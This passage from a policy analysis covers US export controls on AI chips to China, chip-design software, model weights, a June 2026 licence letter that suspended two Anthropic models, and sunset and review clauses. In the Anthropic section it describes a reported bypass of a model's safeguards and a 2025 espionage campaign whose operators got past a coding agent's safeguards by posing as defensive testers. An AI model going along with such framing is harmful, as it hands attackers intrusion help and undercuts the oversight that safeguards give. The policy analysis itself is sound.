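Hopper is the generation of Nvidia chips that includes the H200, and Nvidia did not say how much of the $2.4 billion came from the H200. Reuters reported a price of about $27,000 per H200 at the end of 2025. At that price, $2.4 billion would pay for at most 89,000 chips.

CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* attributes the Hong Kong figure to two unnamed people. That figure is hard to reconcile with the sales figure, because 600,000 chips at $27,000 each would be worth about $16 billion. Nvidia may not yet have counted most of them as sold, or the estimate may be too high. Either way, tens of thousands of the chips were probably running in mainland China by late 2026, not counting smuggled ones.

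On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping licensed Hopper products to China. Colette Kress, then its interim chief executive, gave no reason. Congress was investigating the company's dealings with Megaspeed at the time, and the Chinese government was still restricting imports.

### Would the sales pay for research?

Huang argues that selling to China helps pay for American research and keeps Chinese developers using American software, and that a ban pushes China to build its own chips faster. He told a Senate committee in December 2026 that the United States benefits when the world's AI infrastructure runs on American technology, and that Americans should get the most advanced chips first and in larger numbers than any other country (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*).

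Revenue matters less during a boom. The $2.4 billion of Hopper sales came to about 2 per cent of Nvidia's revenue that quarter. Huang has put the whole Chinese AI market at $50 billion. If Nvidia won all of it, that would equal about 11 per cent of its annual revenue at the latest rate. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports a forecast by the investment bank Jefferies that the November 2026 limits on remote access could cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion of data-centre revenue in the next year. Kress replied that other customers were waiting, so total revenue would not suffer.

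The January rule's supply certification is another problem for this argument. Exporters may sell China only chips whose production takes nothing from American buyers, so they can earn the additional Chinese revenue only if they have spare capacity. Nvidia told Chinese clients in December 2025 that it would add capacity to make H200s, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025), but its factories and memory suppliers were already busy with newer chips.

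Nvidia can also earn Chinese revenue without the H200. Reuters reported in October 2026 that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker product that the export rules allow, at a combined list price above $35 billion. That is more than 14 times the quarter's Hopper sales, though orders can fall through. If most of the cards are delivered, the threshold will have preserved much more revenue than the special licences did.

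### Would sales keep Chinese developers on American software?

AI developers mostly use libraries of ready-made routines, and most of those libraries work best with CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. A team that moves to Huawei's chips has to replace some routines, find new errors and tune its programs again. The more code a company writes for CUDA, the more work it takes to switch. Supporters of sales hope this dependence will keep Chinese companies as customers and give Washington something to withhold later.

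Chinese companies sought far more H200s than BIS approved, which suggests that they find the chip attractive. CNA describes it as especially useful for training when combined with Nvidia's software. But The Information, a technology publication, reported in July 2026 that Chinese officials would let companies buy only limited numbers of H200s for training and wanted them to favour Chinese chips for inference, the everyday work of running models. If companies follow that advice, they will adapt their inference software to Chinese chips and use Nvidia's for training, where Chinese chips are weakest.

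Chinese developers have also continued to use Nvidia's software without official sales, by renting Nvidia chips abroad, buying permitted cards and obtaining some restricted chips illegally. Researchers have found numerical patterns in leading Chinese models which suggest that developers trained them on Blackwell chips, which came after Hopper and which the United States has never allowed Nvidia to sell to China (The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*). If they are right, a ban on sales does not quickly end dependence on American software, which weakens the case for allowing sales, but the ban also failed to keep those chips from Chinese developers, which weakens the case for the ban.

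Dependence also has limited value as a bargaining tool. A cut-off would stop new chips and technical support, but Chinese companies could keep using the H200s they had already bought. Threatening a cut-off also gives buyers a reason to prepare for one.

### Does denial speed up Chinese chipmaking?

China's government wanted a stronger domestic chip industry well before 2022, but the controls gave private companies a reason to want one too, since a company that could buy Nvidia's best chips had little use for Huawei's. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that Chinese firms stepped up work on their own AI chips after the 2022 controls and that Huawei's Ascend 910C made significant progress. It attributes the decision to allow H200 sales partly to officials' belief that controlled sales could slow this effort.

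The main test is how much computing power Huawei can produce. Kessler put its 2025 output at no more than 200,000 chips. Even if all of them were 910Cs, which have a TPP of roughly 12,800 each, they would total about 2.6 billion TPP. The 879,868 American chips that BIS approved for China total about 13.9 billion, counting each as an H200, so they would have supplied more than five times as much computing power as Kessler's upper limit for Huawei.

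Huawei's production has been growing, however. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that the company planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, roughly double the number for 2025. This implies about 300,000 in 2025, 50% above Kessler's limit. No reliable production count for 2026 is public. If Huawei met its target, its chips would supply about 7.7 billion TPP, still well below the American approvals but enough to show that domestic supply can grow quickly.

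Whether the controls caused that growth depends on what limits Huawei. If it lacks customers, American chips would take sales from it and slow its progress. If it lacks factory capacity and memory, it can already sell everything it makes, and H200 imports would mostly add to China's total chip supply. Chinese buyers' large orders for both American and domestic chips fit the second explanation better. In either case, restrictions on chipmaking tools limit Huawei's capacity, and the January rule did not lift them.

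The Chinese government seems to give some weight to the first explanation. In December 2025 officials considered requiring companies to buy domestic chips in a set ratio to H200s, and Business Standard reported concerns that imports could slow domestic progress. In January 2026 David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, said China was "rejecting" the H200 (Roy, 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*). These reactions support Huang's claim that imports would hurt Chinese chipmakers, but they also show why US permission to export may not have that effect, since Chinese officials who fear it can limit the imports.

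Past controls may have increased this caution. The United States allowed, blocked and again allowed sales of the H20 to China within four months. This gave Chinese companies good reason to doubt future American supply, and that doubt can persist even after sales are allowed again.

### The case against sales

Opponents of these sales point to China's shortage of computing power. Chinese AI companies have skilled engineers and money, but chips are the hardest thing for them to get. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not a lack of funds. Black-market prices also suggest a shortage. By the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, roughly three times the price a year earlier.

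New chips add capability as soon as a company installs them. The H200 has the same total processing performance (TPP) as the H800s that DeepSeek used to train V3, so a company with 10,000 H200s could repeat V3's final training run in about 12 days, if its software kept the chips equally busy. Several Chinese companies had obtained that many by November 2026. The benefits that Huang expects would take years to arrive and would depend on Chinese companies staying with American products.

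In January 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, based his argument mainly on timing. He wrote that China is several years behind in making advanced chips in quantity, and that the most powerful AI systems will probably appear during those years. On that view, the United States should not sell China chips while China cannot make enough of its own. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026) sets Amodei's position against Huang's. The disagreement depends partly on how long the competition will last. Extra computing power now matters most if the next few years decide it, but revenue, market share and software habits would matter more if it lasts decades.

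Amodei's company competes with Chinese AI developers, as Nvidia profits from selling to them, so both men have a commercial interest in their answer.

Other opponents doubt that BIS can keep the chips from military users. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for BYD. All four companies are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies. Chris McGuire, a former US official, called it "astonishing" that such companies received more than 30 per cent of the approvals, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. The Pentagon listed some approved buyers only after BIS had cleared their licences, and listing does not by itself prevent a company from receiving American goods. Still, the certification against military use depends heavily on what buyers disclose.

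Two later reports strengthened these doubts. Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026) reported that a Chinese university with close ties to the army bought H200s in October 2026 although it was on a US export blacklist. Nvidia's chief lawyer also told Congress that the company had passed the draft licence conditions to Alibaba and ByteDance, which proposed edits. Officials commonly discuss conditions with applicants. Consulting buyers can reveal unworkable terms, but it also lets the companies under scrutiny argue for weaker checks. Nobody outside the government knows whether BIS adopted their edits.

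Supporters of selling the H200 to China can answer that it is two generations behind Nvidia's current Rubin chips, and that Chinese companies could rent better chips abroad until November 2026. Both points make the added risk smaller than the number of chips suggests. But a November rule limits that rental, so each H200 sold in China now adds more risk than it would have a year earlier.

### When the buyer's government refuses

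The low sales weaken estimates of what American controls cost. Huang's $50 billion and ITIF's $77 billion count Chinese purchases that American companies could lose. But in 2026 the US government allowed the sale of hundreds of thousands of chips, and most still did not enter mainland China. Ending a control would recover only the sales that the Chinese government is willing to accept, so any estimate of collateral cost should leave out the rest.

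Few chips arrived, so the licences had little opportunity to do harm, and the low numbers do not show whether the policy was safe or its opponents' warnings were right. But the licences let Chinese officials choose how many chips to take and for what purpose, and they chose training, where China's own chips were weakest. China could therefore gain computing power without much of the dependence that was supposed to justify the sales. The stock in Hong Kong could add far more if those officials decided to let it in.

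A seller that builds stock for such a market also takes a risk that a US licence does not remove, as Nvidia found with the H20. BIS could ask for evidence of Chinese import approval before it counts a buyer's order as firm. Fewer chips would then be set aside for buyers who cannot import them, but sales would slow further.

The same dispute will return with newer products. Trump said in November 2026 that Nvidia might sell Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced (CNA, *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, 2026). A chip's age is a poor guide to whether to sell it. The B200, a Blackwell chip, has more than twice the H200's TPP, and an old chip can still be very useful to a country that cannot make its equal. If Huawei can make a comparable chip in large numbers by the time Blackwell sales are considered, selling the B200 would help China less, and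 refusing would cost Nvidia sales for little gain in security.

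## Can software and AI models be controlled without cutting off ordinary users?

Controls on chips work partly because factories make a limited number of chips, someone has to ship them, and inspectors can count them. Another copy of a program costs almost nothing and can cross a border in minutes. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes Kimi K3, a Chinese AI model with 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). At one byte each, they take up 2.8 terabytes, which fits on a single hard drive.

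Much software never crosses a border, because customers send requests over the internet to the seller's computers, which send back the results. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* notes that an AI company can keep its model in the United States and still sell the model's abilities worldwide. The seller usually knows a customer's e-mail address, payment card and approximate location but rarely their nationality, and customers can disguise their location by routing traffic through another country.

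A seller can switch off a remote service within minutes, but nobody can recall a downloaded copy. Remote software is therefore unusually easy to control, and also easy to control too broadly, because switching it off affects every user at once.

### Chip-design software, May to July 2025

Engineers use electronic design automation (EDA) software to lay out the billions of transistors on a chip and test the design before manufacturing. Two American companies, Synopsys and Cadence, dominate the market along with a US-based division of the German company Siemens.

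In August 2022 BIS required licences for software that designs gate-all-around transistors, a structure used in the most advanced chips. The rule did not affect most design software. In late May 2025 BIS imposed much broader restrictions through private letters to the three suppliers. Cadence told investors that it needed a licence to supply common EDA software to anyone in China, and to Chinese military users anywhere. Chinese companies that designed washing machine controllers lost access along with those that designed AI chips.

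Synopsys received its letter on 29 May, withdrew its financial forecasts and stopped selling in China. BIS withdrew the letters on 2 July as part of a trade truce in which China agreed to speed up its rare-earth licences.

China supplied about 16 per cent of Synopsys' revenue in its 2024 financial year (roughly $1 billion) and about 12 per cent of Cadence's (roughly $550 million). If revenue arrived evenly through the year, five weeks without any Chinese sales would cost Synopsys around $95 million and Cadence around $53 million. Customers often pay for several years at once, so some of that revenue was probably delayed rather than lost.

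The companies' results differed widely. Synopsys reported revenue of $1.74 billion for the quarter to the end of July, slightly below the range it had forecast before the letter, despite adding the sales of a newly acquired company. Its shares fell by more than a third in a day. The chief executive blamed the restrictions for disrupting new design projects in China, but he also blamed problems at a large factory customer and the company's own product decisions. Cadence was under the same restrictions for over a month of its own quarter but raised its forecast for the year. The letters evidently did some damage, but it can't be separated from other factors in either company's figures.

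It is also hard to see how the five-week ban improved security. Customers normally install design software on their own computers under time-limited licences, so most could keep working without updates or support. A longer ban would have hurt Chinese designers more, but also given them more reason to switch to Chinese suppliers.

### The control on model weights

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, better known for its caps on chips, also contained the first US export control written for AI models. It covered model weights, the parameters a model learns in training. Anyone who has a model's weights and knows its structure can run it on their own machines without the developer's safeguards or permission.

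BIS's control on model weights covered only closed models (those whose developers keep the weights private) trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It exempted any closed model less powerful than the best open one, so the threshold for control would have risen as open models improved. Exporting covered weights would have required a licence, with exceptions for companies based in the United States and its close allies.

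To see how much computing 10^26 operations represents, take Nvidia's H100, which can perform about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. If a training run achieves 40 per cent of that speed, the number of chips needed is:

chips = 10^26 / (0.4 × 989 × 10^12 × seconds of training)

Reaching the threshold of 10^26 training operations in 100 days would take about 29,000 H100s. On the same assumptions, the final training run of DeepSeek's V3 took about 4 × 10^24 operations, a twenty-fifth of the threshold. A developer can easily check a limit on training operations, but it measures computation rather than ability, and an efficient developer can build a capable model well below it.

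The control would probably have done little collateral damage, because most developers of closed models did not want to hand over their weights and it did not affect customers who used a model over the internet. Chris McGuire, a former official, said on ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* that the Biden administration had generally exempted foreign nationals inside the United States from its controls on emerging technology, to avoid disrupting American business.

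BIS never enforced the control. Even if it had, the control would not have stopped a foreign user from getting dangerous help from a model running in an American data centre.

### The letter of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released two versions of one AI model on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against misuse, especially hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and the company offered it only to selected organisations for defensive security work.

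Three days later Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs a licence for exports that the published rules would otherwise allow. The letter, quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), required a licence before Anthropic could send either model to any destination worldwide or give it to any "foreign person", wherever that person was, including the company's own foreign employees in the United States.

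The letter arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and took effect immediately. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) reports that Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because the order also covered foreigners in the United States. Checking passports would not have been enough either. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the regulations do not treat lawful permanent residents as foreign persons, so Anthropic would have needed to know each user's immigration status. Large business customers would have had to check their staff's status too.

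On 26 June Lutnick lifted the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but only for Anthropic's foreign staff and for organisations named in an annex, including their foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards than Fable 5, but it came back first because it had a small number of known customers. Fable 5, the version for the public, remained unavailable.

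Lutnick withdrew the whole requirement on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. By then the company had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers, to block the method that had worried officials. It had also promised the government early access to future models. According to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026), it was unclear which of these changes had persuaded officials.

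### How dangerous was the bypass?

The letter cited a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use Anthropic's models (Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026). Researchers at Amazon had reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and the administration says Anthropic did not respond seriously. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that the decision was based on the government's own evaluation of the risk and not on a phone call from Amazon's chief executive (S&P Global, 2026).

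Officials had some reason to worry. Woodward and Rogoyski describe an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used the company's coding agent against about thirty organisations. The operators got past its safeguards by presenting the work as defensive testing, and the agent carried out an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded, but the case showed that a foreign state could exploit an American model without possessing its weights. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, export lawyer Dilyn Loveless sets out the government's case that export controls have always covered intangible technology and exist to govern dual-use capabilities such as frontier AI models.

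Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) disputes that this bypass was dangerous. The Amazon researchers had used it to make the model find several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic says that less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and that all eight other models it tested could write the same demonstration. If so, foreign intelligence services could get elsewhere whatever the ban denied them. The company also says that government testers judged both its old and its new safeguards to be extraordinarily strong.

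The company ran those tests itself, and the government has published no evidence to counter them. Kessler said a testing centre elsewhere in the Commerce Department does the assessments, but he did not release any. Without that evidence, outsiders cannot tell whether officials overreacted to a minor flaw or took it as a sign that worse ones would follow. Anthropic itself expects that someone will eventually find a bypass that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour.

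James Lewis, a technology analyst writing for CEPA, argues that China may already have comparable tools. A July 2026 test by British and American government institutes partly contradicts his claim. The institutes compared Kimi K3, then the strongest open-weight model they had measured, with closed models whose safeguards they had switched off.

| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|
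| Full control gained through 41 recent browser-engine flaws | 0 | About 20 |
| Average progress through a 32-step simulated network attack | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks in ten attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 |

By this measure, the most capable American models were worth protecting. But the comparison shows what an attacker might gain by defeating every safeguard, and the Amazon method apparently came nowhere near defeating them all.

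Some observers doubted that security was the only motive. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government had then put it on a national security blacklist. Froman's *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* lists that dispute among the possible causes, along with a report that Anthropic had shared a powerful model with a South Korean telecoms company without White House permission.

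### What the shutdown cost

The order did not target American users or most foreign ones, yet all of them lost the models for 18 days, so nearly all the lost use was collateral. Anthropic published no figure for lost revenue. Customers could still use its older models, which limited the damage for routine work.

Security teams were among those who lost most, because they used the models to find flaws before attackers did. *Anthropic's Mythos Recall and the White House's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026) notes that close US allies were already relying on Mythos to check critical systems. Two days after the order, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift it. A control on a hacking tool can reduce security as well as income if it mostly stops defenders.

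The episode also raised concerns in allied countries about depending on American AI. Woodward and Rogoyski, who work in Britain, conclude that even allied governments can now lose access to American models within days, and they recommend negotiating guarantees of access and keeping open models in reserve. Chatham House called the American approach volatile in *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Kerry (2026) argues in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models* that the episode also worked against the administration's effort to sell American AI abroad.

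*Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) reports the most concrete signs of a commercial reaction. The day after the order, the Chinese company Z.ai released an open model and advertised that anyone could download it. A Japanese laboratory marketed a model as free of export-control risk, and Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on a Chinese one. Training such models takes longer than a day or two, so the order can have influenced only the timing and the marketing. The paper also cites Singapore's national model, but that had already moved to a Chinese base in 2025. Nobody has yet measured how many customers switched because of the June letter.

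### Is using a model an export?

The legal basis for controlling access to models is also uncertain. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that letting a foreign customer use software remotely was not an export if the seller transferred no technology or source code. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the opinions were still on the BIS website when Lutnick wrote his letter, and that Congress was considering a bill to give BIS the power he assumed it already had.

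Commerce could answer that access to a model can amount to a transfer because of distillation, in which a developer sends the model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The *Harvard Law Review* essay finds this unconvincing because the regulations do not treat showing the machine-readable form of a program to a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though engineers can, with difficulty, reconstruct the source code from it.

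On 23 June, an American customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada sued to overturn the letter. If remote use is an export, a company that sells security software or other AI services over the internet could receive a similar letter, and there is no published limit it could follow to avoid one.

### Narrower alternatives

Officials could base a control on a list of named users. The exemption of 26 June listed who could have Mythos 5. That approach suits a product with a few hundred known customers, but it leaves out everyone else, so for a public product the government would have to name the people it wants to exclude.

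A list of forbidden users would have left nearly all of Fable 5's customers unaffected, but it would have missed anyone using a false name. Cadence pleaded guilty in July 2025 to selling design software to a Chinese military university that BIS had listed in 2015. The university had bought under other names, and some Cadence staff knew who the customer was. An intelligence service would find it even easier to hide its identity when opening an account for an AI model.

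Screening could catch some of these users. Suppose that 1,000 of a model's ten million users work for hostile intelligence services, and that an automated check flags 90 per cent of them and 1 per cent of everyone else. It would catch 900 hostile users and wrongly stop about 100,000 harmless ones, whereas a total ban would stop all 9,999,000 harmless users. Those wrongly stopped by the check could regain access by proving who they are, so most would be locked out for hours rather than weeks. The check would miss 100 hostile users, who might still do serious damage.

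Restricting specific capabilities would have kept more users online. Anthropic could have blocked hacking-related requests to Fable 5, or sent them to an older model, and left the rest running. The settlement of 30 June came close to this. Its new classifier blocks the reported method more than 99 per cent of the time, by Anthropic's count, but it also blocks more harmless coding requests.

Restricting a capability depends on recognising when someone is using it, which is difficult because the same request can come from an attacker or from the engineer responsible for fixing the flaw. The operators of the 2025 espionage campaign disguised their requests as defensive work. A control on hacking would also miss dangers in other fields, such as biology. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) predicts a variant in which countries get different versions of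 the same model. That would be simpler to run than a nationality check, since location is easier to estimate, but it would give allied defenders a weaker tool than American defenders get.

A notice period would have given Anthropic time to fix the problem or to separate its users. The company built its new classifier in under three weeks, so 20 days' notice might have prevented the shutdown. During that time, foreign services could have used the bypass, and nobody could have taken back the model's answers. If the company's account is right, those services would have gained almost nothing. If officials had found a bypass that unlocked every hacking ability, even a week would have been too long. BIS could set the notice period by severity and demand an immediate block on the affected function rather than the whole model.

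The main risk of announcing controls on chip-design software in advance is stockpiling, because customers can renew licences and download updates before the controls take effect. That risk hardly exists for remote access to AI models, since customers cannot store future use of a model that runs on someone else's computers.

Any severity scale needs published criteria. On 18 June, four members of Congress from both parties asked Lutnick what standards he had applied and whether other companies' models had the same capability (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Anthropic has proposed scoring each bypass on how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easily others can find it.

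By Anthropic's account, the Amazon method would score low on the first two measures. It might score high on effort, because Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes it as little more than asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. Criteria would not have removed the disagreement, but they would have made both sides say which score they disputed. A company should not score its own products, since it has an interest in a low result.

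Published criteria can miss dangers that their writers did not anticipate, just as a limit of 10^26 operations would miss an efficient model. They also show attackers which weaknesses the government tolerates. Kessler defended the use of letters by telling Congress that more regulation does not necessarily bring more security. A letter is also faster than a rule. As a compromise, Mayer Brown suggests that BIS list the technical features that concern it in a holding category of the control list, intended for items it has not yet classified. Every developer could then see what is controlled, and BIS could still move quickly.

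The government has so far chosen a voluntary process. Under an executive order of 2 June 2026, developers may give officials access to a new model up to 30 days before release. Earlier testing can find a bypass before the public depends on the model, when a delay costs much less than a recall. It might not have prevented the June shutdown. Anthropic says the government had already helped test Fable 5's safeguards before release, and officials learned of the Amazon method only afterwards.

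## How do sunset and review clauses work?

Anthropic was able to restore Fable 5 in July 2026 because the commerce secretary chose to withdraw his letter. No law required him to reconsider it by a particular date. Most American export controls also stay in place until officials decide to change them. Legislators and agencies can require officials to reconsider controls in several ways, which differ mainly in what happens if nobody acts.

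### Five devices

| Device | Who has to act | When | On what evidence | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunset clause | Whoever wants to keep the control | Before the end date | Any findings the clause requires, sometimes none | The control ends |
| Review clause | The agency named in the law | At set times | The factors listed in the law | The control continues |
| Dated suspension | Whoever wants to keep the control switched off | Before the suspension ends | Usually none | The control returns |
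| Time-limited licence | The company, which reapplies, and the agency, which decides | Before the licence runs out | The company's application | The company loses its permission |
| Comment after a rule takes effect | The public, and then the agency if it wants to change anything | During a set period, often 60 days | The comments | The rule continues |

The last column matters most, because busy officials often do nothing. Under a sunset clause, a control expires unless its supporters get it renewed. A review clause leaves the control in force even if the agency misses its review deadline. American companies can do little about a missed deadline, since the 2018 Act exempts export control decisions from most of the usual rules on challenging an agency in court.

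Comment after a rule takes effect is the weakest of the five. BIS usually tightens its chip rules through interim final rules, so companies must comply with a rule while they are still objecting to it, as they are now doing with the limits on remote access. Kelley Drye's *BIS Extends Suspension Of The Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) traces this freedom to section 1762 of the 2018 Act, which exempts BIS from the usual requirements to give notice, take comments and delay a rule's start. BIS also has no deadline for responding to comments.

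### The 1979 Act and its lapses

Congress included several of these provisions in the Export Administration Act of 1979. Controls imposed for foreign policy reasons, such as showing disapproval of another government, expired after a year unless the president extended them. National security controls had no expiry date, but the Commerce Department had to review the list every three years for items that allies also controlled and every year for the rest. The shorter interval suited items that allies did not control, because foreign suppliers were more likely to replace American sales of them. The Act also let the department raise performance limits annually, so that ageing products would drop off the list.

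Few controls ended solely because of the yearly expiry date. The Commerce Department extended the main foreign policy controls each January, and the main effect of the date was a report to Congress.

The whole Act also had an end date, originally 30 September 1983. Congress repeatedly failed to renew it in time. The table leaves out lapses of a few days.

| Main lapses | Length |
|---|---|
| October to December 1983 | Under 2 months |
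| March 1984 to July 1985 | 15 months |
| September 1990 to March 1993 | 2 years 6 months |
| August 1994 to November 2000 | 6 years 3 months |
| August 2001 to August 2018 | 17 years |

The Act was therefore out of force for about 27 of its 39 years. Disputes over other matters caused some of the delay in renewing it. In 1990, for example, Congress passed a renewal, but President George H. W. Bush refused to sign it because it would have required him to impose sanctions over chemical weapons.

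Exporters still needed licences when the Act lapsed. Each time, the president declared a national emergency and kept the regulations in force under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which lets a president regulate foreign commerce in response to an "unusual and extraordinary threat". Each emergency also had a sunset clause and ended after a year unless the president continued it. Presidents continued the last one every August until 2018.

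The expiry date did not lower the economic cost of the controls, and it made them harder to enforce. Fines under the emergency law were much lower until Congress raised them in 2007, and the US Marshals Service had to deputise BIS investigators so that they could keep their police powers. Members of Congress had little reason to hurry because the emergency orders hid the consequences of missing the deadline. An end date on a single control might work better than one on the whole export control system, but only if officials cannot reimpose the control the next day under another law.

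### The 2018 Act and the European regulation

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 has no end date. Its closest equivalent to an economic test applies to "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security (50 U.S.C. § 4817). Before controlling one, officials must invite comments and consider how far foreign countries are developing it, how the control may affect its development in the United States, and whether the control will keep it from spreading abroad.

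The first factor is close to foreign availability, and the second covers harm at home. But officials only have to weigh these factors, and they do so once, when they choose the technology. The test also covers little of the current system of chip controls. BIS applied it in August 2022 to software for designing gate-all-around transistors. Two months later, BIS set the thresholds for AI chips under its general powers, which did not require the same steps.

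The section also contains a weak review clause. The State Department must propose each such technology to the international groups that agree on control lists. If a group has not adopted the proposal after three years, the responsible agency "may" decide whether the United States should keep its control on its own, but it is not required to consider the question.

The European Union updates its list of controlled items separately from evaluating whether the system works. Under the 2021 dual-use regulation, the European Commission revises the list, normally once a year and mostly to copy what the international groups have decided. A revision takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member governments object, usually within two months. The Commission must also evaluate the whole regulation between September 2026 and September 2028 and report its findings, but every control stays in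 force even if the report is late.

Alekseev and Lin found that the number of customs categories covered by the European list doubled between 2007 and 2023, despite regular updates. Officials updating a list look for items to add and may never have to justify keeping the existing ones.

### Yearly approvals for chip plants in China

Samsung and SK Hynix, the two large South Korean memory makers, produce a substantial share of their chips in China, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes older types of processor in Nanjing. All three need American tools and spare parts. When BIS restricted chipmaking tools in October 2022, it gave these plants a year's permission to keep importing them. In 2023 it replaced that permission with open-ended approvals.

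BIS cancelled the open-ended approvals in the late summer of 2025, effective 31 December. It estimated the change would bring 1,000 more licence applications a year. Around the turn of the year it granted approvals for 2026 instead, so the companies kept their supplies but now have to reapply each year. BIS had said it intended to let existing plants keep running but not expand or upgrade their technology.

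Elly Rostoum, writing for CEPA, calls the TSMC licence a concession to reality, because a refusal would have hurt American toolmakers and industries that rely on chips made in China, such as carmakers and vacuum cleaner producers. The one-year licence keeps those sales going and lets BIS regularly check what the plants are buying. BIS could get the same information by requiring reports under a longer licence. The one-year term adds the power to refuse renewal sooner, which puts plants at risk even when their owners have done nothing wrong.

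### The Affiliates Rule

The Affiliates Rule of September 2025 is an example of a rule suspended until a set date. It extended the Entity List to companies at least half owned by listed ones. BIS put it into force on the day it was announced (Cleary Trade Watch, *BIS Significantly Expands Application of Export Control Restricted Party Lists*, 2025). Exporters had to add up the stakes of different listed owners, so a company owned 30 per cent by one and 20 per cent by another was covered. If an exporter knew that a company had a listed owner but could not find out the size of the stake, it had to investigate further or apply for a licence.

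Ten days later, on 9 October, China announced restrictions on rare earths and magnets, described in Blank Rome's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10* (2025). They covered some foreign-made goods containing as little as 0.1 per cent Chinese rare earths by value, and they included a 50 per cent ownership test like the American one. Presidents Trump and Xi reached a truce in South Korea on 30 October. The United States suspended the Affiliates Rule and China suspended its October measures, each for a year.

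The Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) removed the rule's text from the regulations on 10 November 2025 and reinstated it with effect from 10 November 2026, so the control would return without further official action. The bureau said it would continue to evaluate the security interests at stake during the year, but it set no criteria and did not consider the comments it had received.

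BIS estimated that the suspension would spare exporters 245 licence applications. At its figure of 29.7 minutes each, that is about 121 hours of work nationwide. The real saving must be far larger, because the main burden of the rule is tracing who owns each customer, including the many who turn out to need no licence. An agency that counts only application forms will underestimate what a control costs, and so would a review based on its figures.

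Although the suspension came from a deal with China, Baker McKenzie's *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of New Affiliates Rule* notes that it applies to the subsidiaries of listed organisations in every country. The suspension therefore also eased a control on companies linked to Russia.

As the end date approached, exporters did not know whether the suspension of the Affiliates Rule would be extended. On 23 September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the two governments had extended their truce by two months, to 10 January 2027. He did not mention the rule, and National Law Review's *BIS Affiliates Rule Suspension Extended but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) said companies were "left to assume" it would stay suspended. BIS did not publish the extended suspension until 9 November, the last day of the original one.

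Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) notes that BIS gave no substantive reason for the extension and again put off responding to comments on the rule. By then, more than 13 months had passed since BIS issued it. The rule's text is unchanged, and the rule will take effect again in January unless BIS acts again.

### Dates in recent bills

Some members of Congress want to use fixed time periods to keep controls in place. The SAFE Chips Act, which senators from both parties introduced in December 2025, would require the Commerce Department to refuse licences for chips better than those China could already buy. The ban would last 30 months, and afterwards the department would have to brief Congress a month before loosening the rules. The AI OVERWATCH Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in January 2026, would give Congress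 30 days to review certain chip sales to China before they went ahead.

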